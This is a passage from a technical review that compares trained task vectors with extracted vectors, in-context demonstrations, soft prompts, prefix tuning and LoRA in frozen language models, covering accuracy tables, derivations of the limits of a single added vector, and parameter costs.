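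A vector that only made the model answer with the permitted labels would therefore greatly raise accuracy on the four classification datasets. Ding and colleagues found direct evidence of such an effect. They trained two vectors, adding the first to the input embeddings of the last prompt token and the words that introduce the answer, and the second to the embeddings of the rest of the query. Before the vectors were trained, Idefics2, a model that takes images and text, often ranked the correct answer to a question about an image first among the task's possible answers, yet almost never produced it. The first vector was enough to make the model answer. The second improved the ranking but rarely changed the output when used alone.

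Demonstrations also show the model which labels to use, so learning the labels does not explain how the trained vector beat in-context learning. But it accounts for some of the rise from near zero to 83.5%, which therefore overstates how much the model learns about the tasks from the vector.

### Other positions and several vectors at once

The trained vector still scored 78.4% when injected at the fourth token, where the extracted ones dropped to about 2%. Yang and colleagues conclude that trained vectors are flexible and extracted ones are sensitive to position. But the extracted vectors could hardly have worked in this test, because they came from the fourth token of a prompt with demonstrations. That token is near the start of the first demonstration, before the model has processed much information about the task. A fairer test would extract the vector from the final token and inject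 it at the fourth.

In the three word tasks, putting the vector at the fourth token may also not move it far. A prompt such as "France Answer:" has only about four tokens, including the special token that marks the beginning, so the fourth is often the last or close to it. In long prompts, the later attention layers have to carry the vector's effect to the final token. That evidently works in most of the models, but in Qwen 2.5 32B, moving the vector to the fourth token reduced accuracy from 75.6% to 36.0%.

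Yang and colleagues also state that adding several trained vectors, either at different positions or at different layers, improves performance. On Llama 3.1 8B, extra positions helped by about three points, but using every fourth layer was a point worse than using layer 16 alone. They ran the same settings on seven other models (accuracies in percent):

| Model | One vector | Last five tokens | Every fourth layer | Both | One vector, with demonstrations |
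|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.5 | 82.2 | 84.6 | 51.6 | 85.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3 | 82.3 | 87.7 | 51.5 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.3 | 83.5 | 77.9 | 44.8 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 51.4 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.7 | 80.4 | 78.2 | 46.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.2 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 48.8 | 88.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75.6 | 87.2 | 75.2 | 53.3 | 87.1 |
| Yi 34B | 81.4 | 82.5 | 84.4 | 51.3 | 89.7 |

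More positions helped in six of the eight models. More layers helped in four and hurt in four, with an average gain of 1.3 points, mostly from Llama 2 13B. The results have no error bars, so most of these differences could be noise from training.

The Llama 3.1 8B figure for every fourth layer is also uncertain. A second table, which varies the spacing between layers, gives 86.4% instead of 82.4%. That is also the score for the last five tokens in the main table, so it may be a copying error. The second table gives 82.4% for every second layer and 88.5% for every eighth. If those are right, a few extra layers help this model, but adding more can cancel the benefit.

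### Why using both fails

Using five positions and every fourth layer together reduces accuracy to around 50% in every model. Yang and colleagues trace the drop to the three word tasks and suggest that many vectors overfit such simple tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, this setup has 40 vectors with 163,840 numbers in total, so overfitting is possible.

However, the word tasks must have failed almost completely. If all three scored zero, the four classification datasets would need to average 90% to give an overall mean of 51.4%, and they can't have averaged much more than that. Overfitting alone is unlikely to have caused this, because early stopping keeps the version of each vector that does best on validation examples, which weren't used to fit it. If a vector had memorized the training pairs and stopped working on other queries, an earlier version would have scored higher and been kept instead.

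Another possibility is that the vectors damage the query. In "France Answer:", the last five tokens include the country. Vectors added at layer 0 and every fourth layer after that change the representation of "France" before the model has retrieved anything about it, and keep changing it afterwards. A film review has many more tokens, and most of them receive no vector. Leaving the query word out of the injected positions would test this.

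### Adding a vector to a prompt with demonstrations

Yang and colleagues also trained a separate vector on prompts with demonstrations, which they drew from labelled examples not used as training queries. When the prompt contained eight demonstrations, this vector raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from just under 80% to 84.6%, while function vectors and extracted vectors lowered it.

The kinds of prompt used in training probably matter. Ding and colleagues trained one version of their vectors only on queries without demonstrations. Adding a demonstration to the prompt lowered that version's accuracy on Hendel and colleagues' tasks from 91.5% to 88.9%. Vectors trained on prompts with and without demonstrations scored 92.1% without a demonstration and 92.2% with one.

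In the three largest models, the vector by itself did not clearly beat demonstrations, and the best results came from combining the two:

| Model | Eight demonstrations | Vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81.9 | 78.2 | 88.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 85.4 | 75.6 | 87.1 |
| Yi 34B | 81.3 | 81.4 | 89.7 |

So the advantage over in-context learning in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't carry over to these models, at least when the vector enters at the middle layer. An earlier layer might do better, as it did in the smaller model. Demonstrations add 8 to 11 points to the vector's accuracy here, so they must supply something that one vector at the middle layer does not.

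### Choosing the short-sighted answer

Most of these tasks have one short correct answer. To test longer outputs, Yang and colleagues used Myopic, a dataset from the steering literature. Each question offers a smaller reward now or a larger one later, such as one film tonight or two films in a week. The goal is to make the model choose the immediate reward. They trained a vector at the middle layer using questions from a set of 500 and tested it on 450 others. ChatGPT-5 rated each response from 0 to 10, with 10 for the immediate reward and 0 for the delayed reward or an irrelevant response.

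The trained vector got higher ratings than extracted vectors, function vectors and in-context learning. In the other models Yang and colleagues tried, it also beat the extracted vector and in-context learning. This shows that the loss works with answers of several tokens, but it is weaker evidence about complex generation, which is how they describe the task. The desired behaviour is the same for every question, which is close to what steering vectors were designed for, and the model can get a high rating by repeating one of two options from the prompt. Writing summaries or worked solutions to maths problems would be a much harder test of a single vector, because each query would require different content.

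### State vectors and I2CL, one layer at a time

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues compared their trained vector with the state vector and I2CL on SST-2 in Llama 2 7B. The trained vector was more accurate at every layer. A full run of training and evaluation took 58 seconds for the trained vector, 66 for I2CL and 91 for the state vector.

The accuracy comparison is not a fair test of the other two methods because it injects each at only one layer. Normally a state vector covers about 14 of this model's layers and I2CL covers all of them. The comparison shows that a free vector is the better choice when only one layer is available, but in practice all the layers are available. Kwon and colleagues ran both state vectors and I2CL in their normal form in Llama 2 7B, where calibrated I2CL slightly beat demonstrations, but they did not include the trained vector of Yang and colleagues. The trained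 vector and I2CL still need a direct comparison with the same labels and with I2CL using all of its layers.

### Later tests of trained vectors

Jhingran (2026), in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, trained a single vector per task as a baseline for another method. The model was GPT-2-large, which has 812 million parameters and dates from 2019. The tasks were eight changes of word form and antonyms, and the vector entered at the middle layer. These are the accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over three seeds:

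| Task | Trained vector | Ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Present to gerund (walk → walking) | 57 ± 5 | 82 ± 3 |
| Present to past | 65 ± 2 | 82 ± 5 |
| Present to past perfect | 56 ± 20 | 68 ± 1 |
| Singular to plural | 45 ± 20 | 67 ± 4 |
| Gerund to present | 82 ± 2 | 66 ± 2 |
| Past to present | 62 ± 9 | 18 ± 3 |
| Past perfect to present | 52 ± 15 | 43 ± 3 |
| Plural to singular | 57 ± 12 | 25 ± 11 |
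| Antonyms | 42 ± 3 | 70 ± 2 |

The trained vector averaged about 58%, while extracted task vectors scored 10% or less on every task, which supports the claim that training beats extraction. Demonstrations also averaged about 58%, and they and the trained vector each did better on a different set of tasks, so the results don't show a general advantage over in-context learning.

The trained vector outperforms ten demonstrations only on tasks that return a word to its basic form. GPT-2-large can do these tasks with the vector, but often fails to infer them from the demonstrations. On converting past tense to present, the vector scores 62% and the demonstrations 18%. This is the clearest example of a trained vector exceeding the limit that in-context learning places on extracted vectors. The vector does worse than demonstrations on antonyms and on tasks that add an ending, where demonstrations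 work well.

These numbers are uncertain because each seed used only 100 test queries per task, and on two tasks the standard deviation across seeds was 20 points. The baseline vector may also have needed more training if it used the same learning rate as Jhingran's main method, 0.0001, which is a tenth of Yang and colleagues' rate.

The two-vector method of Ding and colleagues is similar, though it isn't a replication either. It trains on labels with the model's weights frozen, and in most of the models its vectors total 8,192 numbers. On Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks, it averaged 91.5% across five language models, compared with 90.8% for 15 demonstrations. Its largest lead in any one model was about one percentage point, so both methods may be near the highest score possible on these tasks.

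Ding and colleagues also found that, in models that take images, adding their vectors at the input embeddings worked as well as or better than adding them after any later layer, and the gain shrank with depth. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' layer sweep. Sharing a single vector across all the prompt's tokens worked much worse than using two, one for each group of tokens. On text tasks, the shared vector scored 27.5 points lower on average when the two groups' gradients were most similar, and 43.7 points lower when they were least similar. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by training a separate vector for each position.

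### More labels than the prompt gets

The main comparison with in-context learning gives the trained vector far more labelled data than the prompt. On Antonym, training and validation together use 400 labelled pairs, while the prompt contains eight. On the larger datasets, where the test sets have up to 1,000 examples, the same procedure would use up to 1,000 labels. The vector's lead over the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B therefore reflects both a different way of giving the model the task and more labelled examples, about fifty times as many on Antonym.

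One way to separate them would be to train on the same eight examples. The vector would probably overfit, because it has 4,096 free parameters and no examples would be left for early stopping. Even I2CL, which fits far fewer parameters, performed best only with added noise. Dunefsky and Cohan's steering vectors show that training on one example is possible, but they are trained to produce a general behaviour rather than a mapping from inputs to labels.

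Another option is to put all the labelled examples in the prompt. An antonym pair in Yang and colleagues' format takes about six tokens, so 400 pairs would take up about 2,400 of the 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's context window. More demonstrations can help considerably. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning averaged 64.3% with one demonstration, 86.8% with five and 90.8% with fifteen. A prompt with hundreds of demonstrations would be slower to run than a vector, but it might be more accurate than the eight-demonstration baseline.

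Yang and colleagues don't report how accuracy changes with the number of labels. The closest evidence comes from Ding and colleagues, who cut their training sets for image tasks from 1,000 examples to 100 and kept most of the benefit, losing only a few points. That fits the idea that such vectors mostly bring out abilities the model already has, but it doesn't show how well they work with eight or sixteen labels, where a prompt is the obvious alternative.

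## What one added vector cannot express

A trained vector keeps much of its effect even when added at one of the last layers. A vector added after the last layer is simple enough to analyze exactly. The analysis shows which tasks such a vector can't do, however long it is trained, and why adding it earlier can help.

### A vector added after the last layer

Let $h$ be the last token's final hidden state and $u_k$ the row of the unembedding for token *k*. The model's score for that token is $u_k \cdot h$. Adding θ changes it to

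$$z_k = u_k \cdot (h + \theta) = u_k \cdot h + u_k \cdot \theta$$

The last term does not contain $h$, so each token's score moves by the same amount for every query. Training can only set these amounts.

Such a shift can make the model answer with a permitted label, and it can also raise one label's score relative to the other's. Suppose the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative" is 3 for the review "Beautifully acted" and 1 for "Far too long", so the model calls both positive. A vector that lowers this difference by 2 gives 1 and −1, and the model now labels both correctly.

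If the task changes to giving the opposite label, the vector has to shift the difference by some *b* such that 3 + *b* is negative and 1 + *b* is positive. That requires *b* to be below −3 and above −1, which is impossible even with more training data or a better optimizer.

With two labels, then, the vector can only move a threshold along the model's existing ordering of the queries. One can find the best threshold without training a vector, by sorting labelled queries by the difference between their two label scores. This would be a good baseline for vectors trained in late layers, because a vector added at the output can't beat the best threshold.

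Most models normalize the final hidden state before the unembedding, usually by dividing it by its root mean square, ρ. With $w = u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}}$ (and the normalization's fixed scaling factors absorbed into the unembedding), the difference between the two scores is

$$\frac{w \cdot h + w \cdot \theta}{\rho(h + \theta)}$$

The denominator is always positive, so it affects the model's confidence but not its predicted label. The label still depends on whether $w \cdot h$ exceeds a fixed threshold.

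A constant shift can produce different words for different queries. If the vector raises the scores of all capital cities by the same amount, the model will answer "Paris" to "France →" as long as Paris already scored higher than the other capitals for that query. So a variety of correct answers does not prove that the vector changed how the model processes each query.

### How later layers get around the limit

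If the vector is added at an earlier layer, the remaining layers apply a function *F* to $h + \theta$. If *F* were linear, $F(h + \theta)$ would equal $F(h) + F(\theta)$, and the vector would again shift every query's scores by the same amount. Only the nonlinear parts of the later layers, the attention heads and feedforward networks, can make the vector's effect depend on the query.

For example, suppose the hidden state has three numbers, (*m*, *g*, *b*). *m* is the score difference from before, 3 for one review and 1 for the other. For both reviews, *g* is −10 and *b* is 0. After the injection, one frozen layer subtracts 2 × max(0, *m* + *g*) from *m*. The unembedding then uses *m* + *b* as the score difference.

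Without a vector, *m* + *g* is negative, so the layer subtracts nothing and the differences stay at 3 and 1. With θ = (0, 10, 2), *g* becomes 0 and *b* becomes 2. The differences become 3 − 6 + 2 = −1 and 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, which is the reversal that was impossible at the output. The vector is the same for both reviews, but it switches on a calculation that depends on the review and must already be in the frozen weights.

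Attention also lets the same vector have different effects on different prompts. Adding θ to the arrow's hidden state changes the query *q* that the arrow's attention heads compare with each token's key. This can make a head attend more to the country in the prompt, and what the head then copies to the arrow depends on the country.

It is unclear how much trained vectors rely on these nonlinear effects. Yang, Cho and colleagues report that the later layers transform their vectors in a largely linear way. If a single linear map described this completely for every query, the constant-shift limit would apply at all layers. Their seven tasks are not a strict test, because none requires the model to reverse a label it would naturally give.

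### The vector as a single demonstration

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong et al.) derives a different limit. It conjectures that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration that is a linear combination of the real ones. The ICLR 2026 version keeps the single demonstration but describes it more loosely, as "distilled" from the real ones.

The argument concerns linear transformers, which have attention without the softmax and no feedforward networks. Each prompt has its own random matrix *W*, and its demonstrations are pairs of vectors with $y_i = W x_i$. When each pair occupies a single token, earlier work shows that the best one-layer model of this kind predicts

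$$\hat y \propto \sum_i y_i (x_i \cdot x) = \Big(\sum_i y_i x_i^\top\Big) x$$

This is the sum of outer products from the gradient-descent analogy, but here it describes the model exactly.

Dong and colleagues then split each demonstration into three tokens, $x_i$, an arrow and $y_i$, where the arrow starts as a vector of zeros. They show that the training loss has critical points (settings where its gradient is zero) at which the first layer joins each $x_i$ to its $y_i$ and also writes a weighted sum of all the demonstrations into every arrow:

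$$\tilde x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \tilde y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

Injecting this sum next to a bare query gives the model a prompt with one demonstration, $(\tilde x, \tilde y)$. Its prediction is

$$\hat y \propto \tilde y\, (\tilde x \cdot x)$$

The matrix $\tilde y \tilde x^\top$ has rank one, so every prediction is a multiple of the same vector $\tilde y$, and the query affects only the coefficient. Ten real demonstrations can give a matrix of rank up to ten.

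Training need not end at these critical points, although the linear models that Dong and colleagues trained did learn weights with this structure. It is also unclear why a model would form the sums, because models trained with arrows predicted no better than models trained without them. Dong and colleagues explain the sums as backup copies. If training randomly deletes tokens, a weighted sum preserves some information about a deleted demonstration.

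The evidence from pretrained models is indirect. The last arrow draws on all the demonstrations' answers at layer 12, just before the layer where injection works best. In Llama 13B, a vector extracted from ten demonstrations averaged 72.3% across five groups of tasks, about the same as two real demonstrations (72.9%). The vector did better than one real demonstration in four of the five groups, so if it acts as a single demonstration, it is more effective than a typical one.

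### Tasks that run in both directions

A rank-one matrix can't swap two nonzero vectors unless they are equal or opposite. If $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$, then both *x* and *y* are multiples of $\tilde y$, so $y = cx$ and $x = cy$ for some number *c*. Then $c^2 = 1$, so *y* is *x* or −*x*.

Dong and colleagues tested this by mixing tasks with their inverses. For example, the model has to convert lower-case letters to upper case and upper-case letters to lower case in the same prompt. These are some of the accuracies in percent for LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations, or with a vector extracted from ten:

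| Task | One way, demonstrations | One way, vector | Reverse, demonstrations | Reverse, vector | Mixed, demonstrations | Mixed, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100 | 91 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 55 |
| English to French | 83 | 84 | 82 | 70 | 54 | 35 |
| English to Italian | 84 | 78 | 82 | 74 | 70 | 47 |
| Present to gerund | 99 | 95 | 100 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
| Present to past | 98 | 91 | 99 | 96 | 52 | 33 |
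| Singular to plural | 88 | 78 | 94 | 89 | 76 | 51 |

The vector clearly fails on the mixed tasks, but the rank argument is a doubtful explanation because it would also rule out the one-way tasks. If every prediction were a multiple of $\tilde y$, the model couldn't turn both "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", yet with the extracted vector it does this 91% of the time. A language model's later layers already encode which capital belongs to which letter, and the vector only has to trigger that mapping.

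A simpler explanation is that the extracted vector encodes only one of the two directions. If the dummy query is a capital letter, the state at its arrow may represent "convert to lower case" instead of "swap the case". Such a vector would answer queries in that direction at its usual one-way accuracy and get the others, about half of the mix, wrong. Averaged over the eight tasks that Dong and colleagues mixed with a distinct inverse, this predicts 42% accuracy, which matches the observed average. The individual tasks differ from the prediction by up to 14 points, so the exact match is partly luck. Scoring queries from the dummy query's side separately from the rest would test the explanation.

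The exceptions were copying letters and giving antonyms, where the vector scored 98% and 73% in the mixed setting. Dong and colleagues interpret these as the cases *y* = *x* and *y* = −*x*. But both tasks are also the same when input and output are swapped, so the vector does not have to encode the direction of the task.

### Whether the limit applies to trained vectors

In the linear model, the rank-one limit applies to both extracted and trained vectors, because any values for $\tilde x$ and $\tilde y$ give a rank-one matrix. But a pretrained model has a softmax and feedforward networks, and the reversal example shows that one nonlinear layer can be enough for a fixed vector to swap two outputs. Dong and colleagues used only extracted vectors in their language-model experiments, so they did not test whether the limit holds for trained ones.

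Training a free vector on mixed upper-case and lower-case letters would directly test whether a single vector can express this task. LLaMA 7B performs the task perfectly with demonstrations, so it can already do the necessary calculation. If a trained vector scored far above 55%, the failure would come from extraction. A score near 55% at every layer would be much stronger evidence for a limit on single vectors than the present results.

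Dong and colleagues' remedy is to inject several vectors. They keep *N* real demonstrations in the prompt, extract *N* + 1 vectors from separate prompts of ten demonstrations each, and use them to replace the hidden state at every arrow. In Llama 13B with four demonstrations in the prompt, this raised accuracy on mixed tasks to 72.5%, compared with 70.4% when only the hidden state at the last arrow was replaced and 67.2% with the demonstrations alone. Over all tasks, using several vectors instead of one raised accuracy by one point. Several vectors outperformed a single vector in 14 of 20 comparisons, which covered five groups of tasks and prompts with one to four demonstrations.

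These gains are too small to show that rank was the obstacle. The method uses more examples, because the extra vectors come from extra prompts. Trained vectors also improved slightly with extra positions on tasks that don't need two directions.

### Rules spread over several positions

The model may never represent some rules as a single vector at the last arrow. The string-length rule may be one of them, as both single and averaged task vectors did poorly on it. In LLaMA 7B, one demonstration raised accuracy on capitals from 0% to 70%, but the model needed more than seven demonstrations to get above 80% on string length.

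Zheng and colleagues looked for the missing information at the demonstrations' answers. They ran the model on a normal prompt and copied the hidden state at each answer into a prompt with the same number of demonstrations but random answers. In the June 2024 version of the paper, this gave the following accuracies in percent, where 50% is chance:

| Rule | Demonstrations | Averaged task vector | States at all answers |
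|---|---|---|---|
| More than five characters, only *a* and *b* | 78 | 61 | 66 |
| More than five characters, any letters | 72 | 56 | 63 |
| Digit is at least 5 | 64 | 62 | 60 |
| *y* is at least *x*, 8 demonstrations | 57 | 51 | 53 |
| *y* is at least *x*, 16 demonstrations | 71 | 56 | 61 |

Copying several states worked better than using the averaged vector on every rule except the one about digits. On the simplest strings, it recovered 16 of the 28 points that demonstrations add over chance, while the averaged vector recovered 11. So the states at the answers hold some information about the rule, but copying them still works much less well than giving the demonstrations.

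The copied states seem to contain more than a record of each example. When Zheng and colleagues removed the directions encoding string length from these states, accuracy dropped sharply in early layers but hardly at all around layer 13. On the capitals task, the best layer for copying the answer states was earlier than the best layer for copying the last arrow's state, which suggests the model first stores information at the answers and then gathers it at the arrow. They saw no such transition on the string task.

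This explains why extraction from one position can fail, but one vector may still be enough to encode the rule. "More than five characters" is a simple rule, and a vector trained on labelled strings might make the later layers apply it, even though the model never forms that vector itself.

### Fixed and query-dependent vectors

The linear map of Kwon and colleagues did far better than a single fixed vector, although both are applied at the output. Only the scores of the task's labels matter there, so a fixed vector can only move the thresholds between labels. The linear map can do more. For example, setting it to $W = -2I$ would turn $h$ into $-h$ and reverse the order of all the scores.

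The comparison therefore confirms the derivation but is weak evidence about fixed vectors in middle layers, where the rest of the network can make their effect depend on the query. Kwon and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on numerical regression, where the answer has to vary with the input. On linear functions, the squared error was 5.23 with a function vector, 5.13 with the map and 3.97 with demonstrations. Making the vector depend on the query therefore closed only about 8% of the gap between the function vector and demonstrations. On ReLU functions, it closed 60% of a smaller gap, with errors of 3.63 for the function vector, 3.45 for the map and 3.33 for demonstrations.

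### Training the model to form a good vector

All of these methods leave the model's weights unchanged. Yang, Lin and colleagues instead train the model so that a usable task vector forms at a chosen place. Ordinary training did not reliably produce one in their small transformers, which learned tasks such as linear regression ($y = w \cdot x$).

Yang, Lin and colleagues found task vectors only when each output came directly after its input. With a separator between input and output, as in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, they found no evidence of task vectors. This does not fit well with the theory of Dong and colleagues, in which task vectors form at the separators. But Dong and colleagues' model uses linear attention and gives every token an explicit position, while Yang, Lin and colleagues' model uses softmax attention without position encodings.

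Yang, Lin and colleagues found that task vectors were clearest in models of moderate depth and became less distinct with more layers. They suggest that a deeper model relies less on a stored description of the task because it can solve the regression problem directly in one pass. Longer prompts also made the vectors less distinct once extra examples had stopped improving the model's predictions.

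A second training loss, called the task vector prompting loss, is meant to strengthen the vectors. It trains the model to answer a query when a vector from another prompt replaces the demonstrations. Because that prompt does not contain the query, the vector can't carry information about it. The method also fixes the injection point in advance, so there is no need to search the layers afterwards. On linear regression, the resulting model did about as well with the vector as with many demonstrations, and its ordinary in-context learning was comparable to that of a model trained without the extra loss.

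The extra loss trains the layers that read the vector as well as the layers that write it. To compute $w \cdot x$ from a stored $w$, the later layers have to multiply the vector's contents by the query, which a constant shift of the output can't do. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* finds, in a small transformer trained on synthetic tasks, that the abilities to encode and decode a task emerge together. A vector trained in a frozen model can only use the decoding the model has already learned.

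The drawback of using this loss on a pretrained language model is that it requires training the model's weights. Yang, Lin and colleagues ran their regression experiments on models with a hidden size of 64, and six numbers fully described each task, so a single vector had ample room for it. The experiments don't show whether the same loss would produce good vectors for the much more varied tasks of a large model.

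## Accuracy and parameter cost against soft prompts and prefix tuning

Researchers were training small sets of extra parameters for frozen models well before anyone trained a task vector. The two closest methods, soft prompts and prefix tuning, date from 2021. They place trained vectors in front of the input, where attention heads can attend to them like extra tokens, while a task vector changes the hidden state of a token that is already there. The mathematical relation between the methods is simple, but their relative accuracy is harder to judge because several published comparisons run one method far below its normal size.

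### Soft prompts and prefix tuning

A model turns each token into an embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, so an ordinary prompt can contain only the embeddings of real tokens. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant removed this restriction with prompt tuning. They put a few trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, before the input embeddings and train them by gradient descent to make the correct outputs more likely. The model processes these vectors like any other embeddings.

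A soft token, whose vector can take any value, can produce more outputs than real tokens can. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prompted LLaMA 7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 different completions. By varying a single soft token instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions in a non-exhaustive search.

Prefix tuning (Li and Liang, 2021) goes further by adding keys and values to the attention heads at every layer and training them directly instead of computing them from tokens. Li and Liang used it to make GPT-2 turn tables into text, for example "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop" into "Starbucks serves coffee." It did about as well as fine-tuning all the weights, with only about 250,000 trained parameters, or 0.1% of the model. It did slightly worse than fine-tuning at summarizing news articles with BART.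 Fine-tuning scored 37.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, while prefix tuning scored 36.1 with 2% of the parameters and 35.1 with 0.1%.

In the causal models that this literature studies, every soft prompt is equivalent to some prefix. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the soft prompt's states don't depend on the input that follows. Running the model on the soft prompt once and saving the keys and values at each layer therefore produces an equivalent prefix. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) sketches a proof of this equivalence by induction over the layers. The input tokens must keep the same positions relative to the prefix. The equivalence fails in bidirectional models with two or more layers, where the soft prompt's tokens can also attend to the input. The converse is false, because most prefixes do not match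 anything the model would compute from a soft prompt.

### From a prefix to an added vector

Take one attention head at one token, with query vector *q*. The ordinary tokens have keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, and the prefix has trained keys $k'_j$ and values $v'_j$. Leaving out the scaling factor, let

$$Z_X = \sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i), \qquad Z_P = \sum_j \exp(q \cdot k'_j)$$

The softmax now divides every weight by $Z_X + Z_P$ instead of $Z_X$. Separating the ordinary tokens from the prefix gives

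$$a' = (1-\lambda)\, a + \lambda\, b, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z_P}{Z_X + Z_P}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{Z_P}\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k'_j)\, v'_j$$

Here *a* is the head's output without the prefix, and *b* is the output it would give if it could attend only to the prefix. He, Ma and colleagues (2021) derived this form in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*. Peng and colleagues later used the same identity to motivate LIVE, with demonstrations in place of the prefix. In this sense, demonstrations are a prefix whose keys and values the model itself computes.

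With a single prefix position, *b* is the trained value $v'$, and the prefix changes the head's output by $\lambda(v' - a)$. An added vector changes it by θ. Unlike the added vector, the prefix makes a change whose size depends on the query, and it reduces the weight on the head's original output.

For example, suppose that the head's output without a prefix is (4, 0), the prefix value is (0, 10), and $Z_X$ is 9.

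1. For a query that gives the prefix an exponentiated score of 1, λ is 0.1 and the output becomes (3.6, 1).
2. For a query that matches the prefix's key better and gives it a score of 9, λ is 0.5 and the output becomes (2, 5).
3. Adding the vector (0, 1) gives (4, 1) in both cases.

The prefix also loses influence as the input gets longer, because more tokens contribute to $Z_X$. If $Z_X$ is 99 instead of 9, the first query gives (3.96, 0.1). *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes this dilution as a weakness of short prefixes on long inputs. An added vector has the same size for any input.

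A prefix can approximate adding a vector θ to the attention output *a*. If the prefix's key draws about 1% of the attention and its value is 100θ, the output is about 0.99*a* + θ. But this share has to be nearly the same for every query, because a share of 2% would double the shift.

He and colleagues tested how much the weight λ matters by removing it from a 30-position prefix, so that the head's output became *a* + *b*, and training the model to translate English into Romanian. The BLEU score fell only from 35.2 to 34.9. With only one position, *b* would be constant, and the modified method would add a fixed vector to each head's output. So if a prefix does much better than a fixed vector, this is probably because each query gets its own mixture of the 30 values, with λ contributing little.

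A prefix affects every token after it, including all of the input, while the basic trained task vector changes only the last token's state.

### What a prefix can't change

The identity also implies that a prefix cannot change the relative attention among ordinary tokens, because it multiplies all their weights by the same factor, 1 − λ. If a head gives three words weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a prefix with λ = 0.5 changes these to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first word still gets twice as much attention as the second. Fine-tuning the query and key matrices could reverse that order. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but cannot teach a task that needs new attention patterns.

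The experiments in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* can be consistent with this, even though trained prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of language models and longer prefixes changed them more. The total attention on the input falls as λ rises, even though the ratios stay fixed. The ratios also stay fixed only if the layer's inputs do, and a prefix at the first layer changes the hidden states that determine the second layer's attention.

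An added vector is slightly less restricted here than a prefix. If θ is added just before an attention layer, the last token's query becomes $W_Q(h + \theta)$, leaving aside normalization. The score of token *i* then changes by $k_i \cdot W_Q\theta$, which is different for each token. The vector can therefore change the attention ratios in that layer, whereas a prefix can change them only from the following one.

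None of this sets a limit for whole networks, because so much depends on the frozen weights. Petrov and colleagues themselves construct a transformer in which one soft token can specify any mapping from an input token to an output token. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes a later proof that a suitable prefix can make a pretrained transformer approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function. The proof constructs the prefix by hand and does not show that training would find it. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat the pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor that averages over its training tasks, and a prompt as evidence about which of those tasks is the current one. On this view, some target tasks require changing the weights because no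 prompt can reach them.

### Parameters and context length

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096. Its keys and values are narrower, at 1,024 numbers each per layer, because groups of heads share them. A LoRA update of rank *r* to a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns trains *r*(*m* + *n*) numbers. The costs are:

| Method | Numbers trained | Extra positions in the context |
|---|---|---|
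| One added vector | 4,096 | 0 |
| 2-position prefix at one layer | 4,096 | 2, at that layer only |
| Rank-1 LoRA on one output projection | 8,192 | 0 |
| 20-token soft prompt | 81,920 | 20 |
| One added vector at every layer | 131,072 | 0 |
| 20-position prefix at every layer | 1,310,720 | 20 |
| Rank-16 LoRA on all query and value matrices | 6,815,744 | 0 |

The 20-position prefix trains 320 times as many numbers as a single vector, but that is only about 0.016% of the model's parameters. A state vector doesn't belong in this table because all of its numbers (57,344 over 14 layers of Llama 2 7B) are copied from activations, not trained.

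A method with fewer trained parameters does not always use less memory. A soft prompt has a sixteenth as many trained parameters as a prefix of the same length, but both take up the same memory while the model runs, because the model computes and stores keys and values for the soft prompt at every layer. At 16-bit precision, 20 positions of either take 2.6 megabytes, compared with 8 kilobytes for a task vector.

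Li and Liang's method also trains far more parameters than it keeps, because they generate the prefix from a smaller matrix with a feedforward network, which they discard after training. In their table-to-text experiments, the network takes 512 numbers for each prefix position and outputs all of that position's keys and values. In Llama 3.1 8B, the keys and values for one position total 65,536 numbers, so a single matrix mapping 512 numbers to 65,536 would have 33.6 million entries.

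Training few parameters mostly saves storage. It still takes substantial compute, because the gradient has to pass through the frozen model. In Li and Liang's experiments, an epoch over 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours with prefix tuning and 0.3 hours with full fine-tuning. The best method in He et al. trains at most 6.7% of the parameters, but it took 1 to 1.5 times as long as full fine-tuning because it needed more epochs to converge.

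Twenty extra positions add little to the computation needed to run a model. If the server has saved their keys and values, the only extra work is for each new token to attend to 20 more positions. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, reports that Li and Liang's prefixes ranged from 10 to 200 positions. Even 200 positions take up less than half of a 512-token context and a negligible part of the 128,000 tokens that Llama 3.1 accepts. Replacing a prefix with a vector therefore saves little context, unlike replacing hundreds of demonstrations.

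### The trained vector on SST-2

Yang, Cho and colleagues compared their trained vector with LoRA and prefix tuning on SST-2, the film-review dataset, in Llama 3.1 8B. They kept all three methods to a similar number of parameters. The vector changes the last token's state at the first layer, LoRA makes a rank-1 update to that layer's output projection, and the prefix has two positions at the same layer. Times are means per example:

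| | Trained vector | LoRA | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
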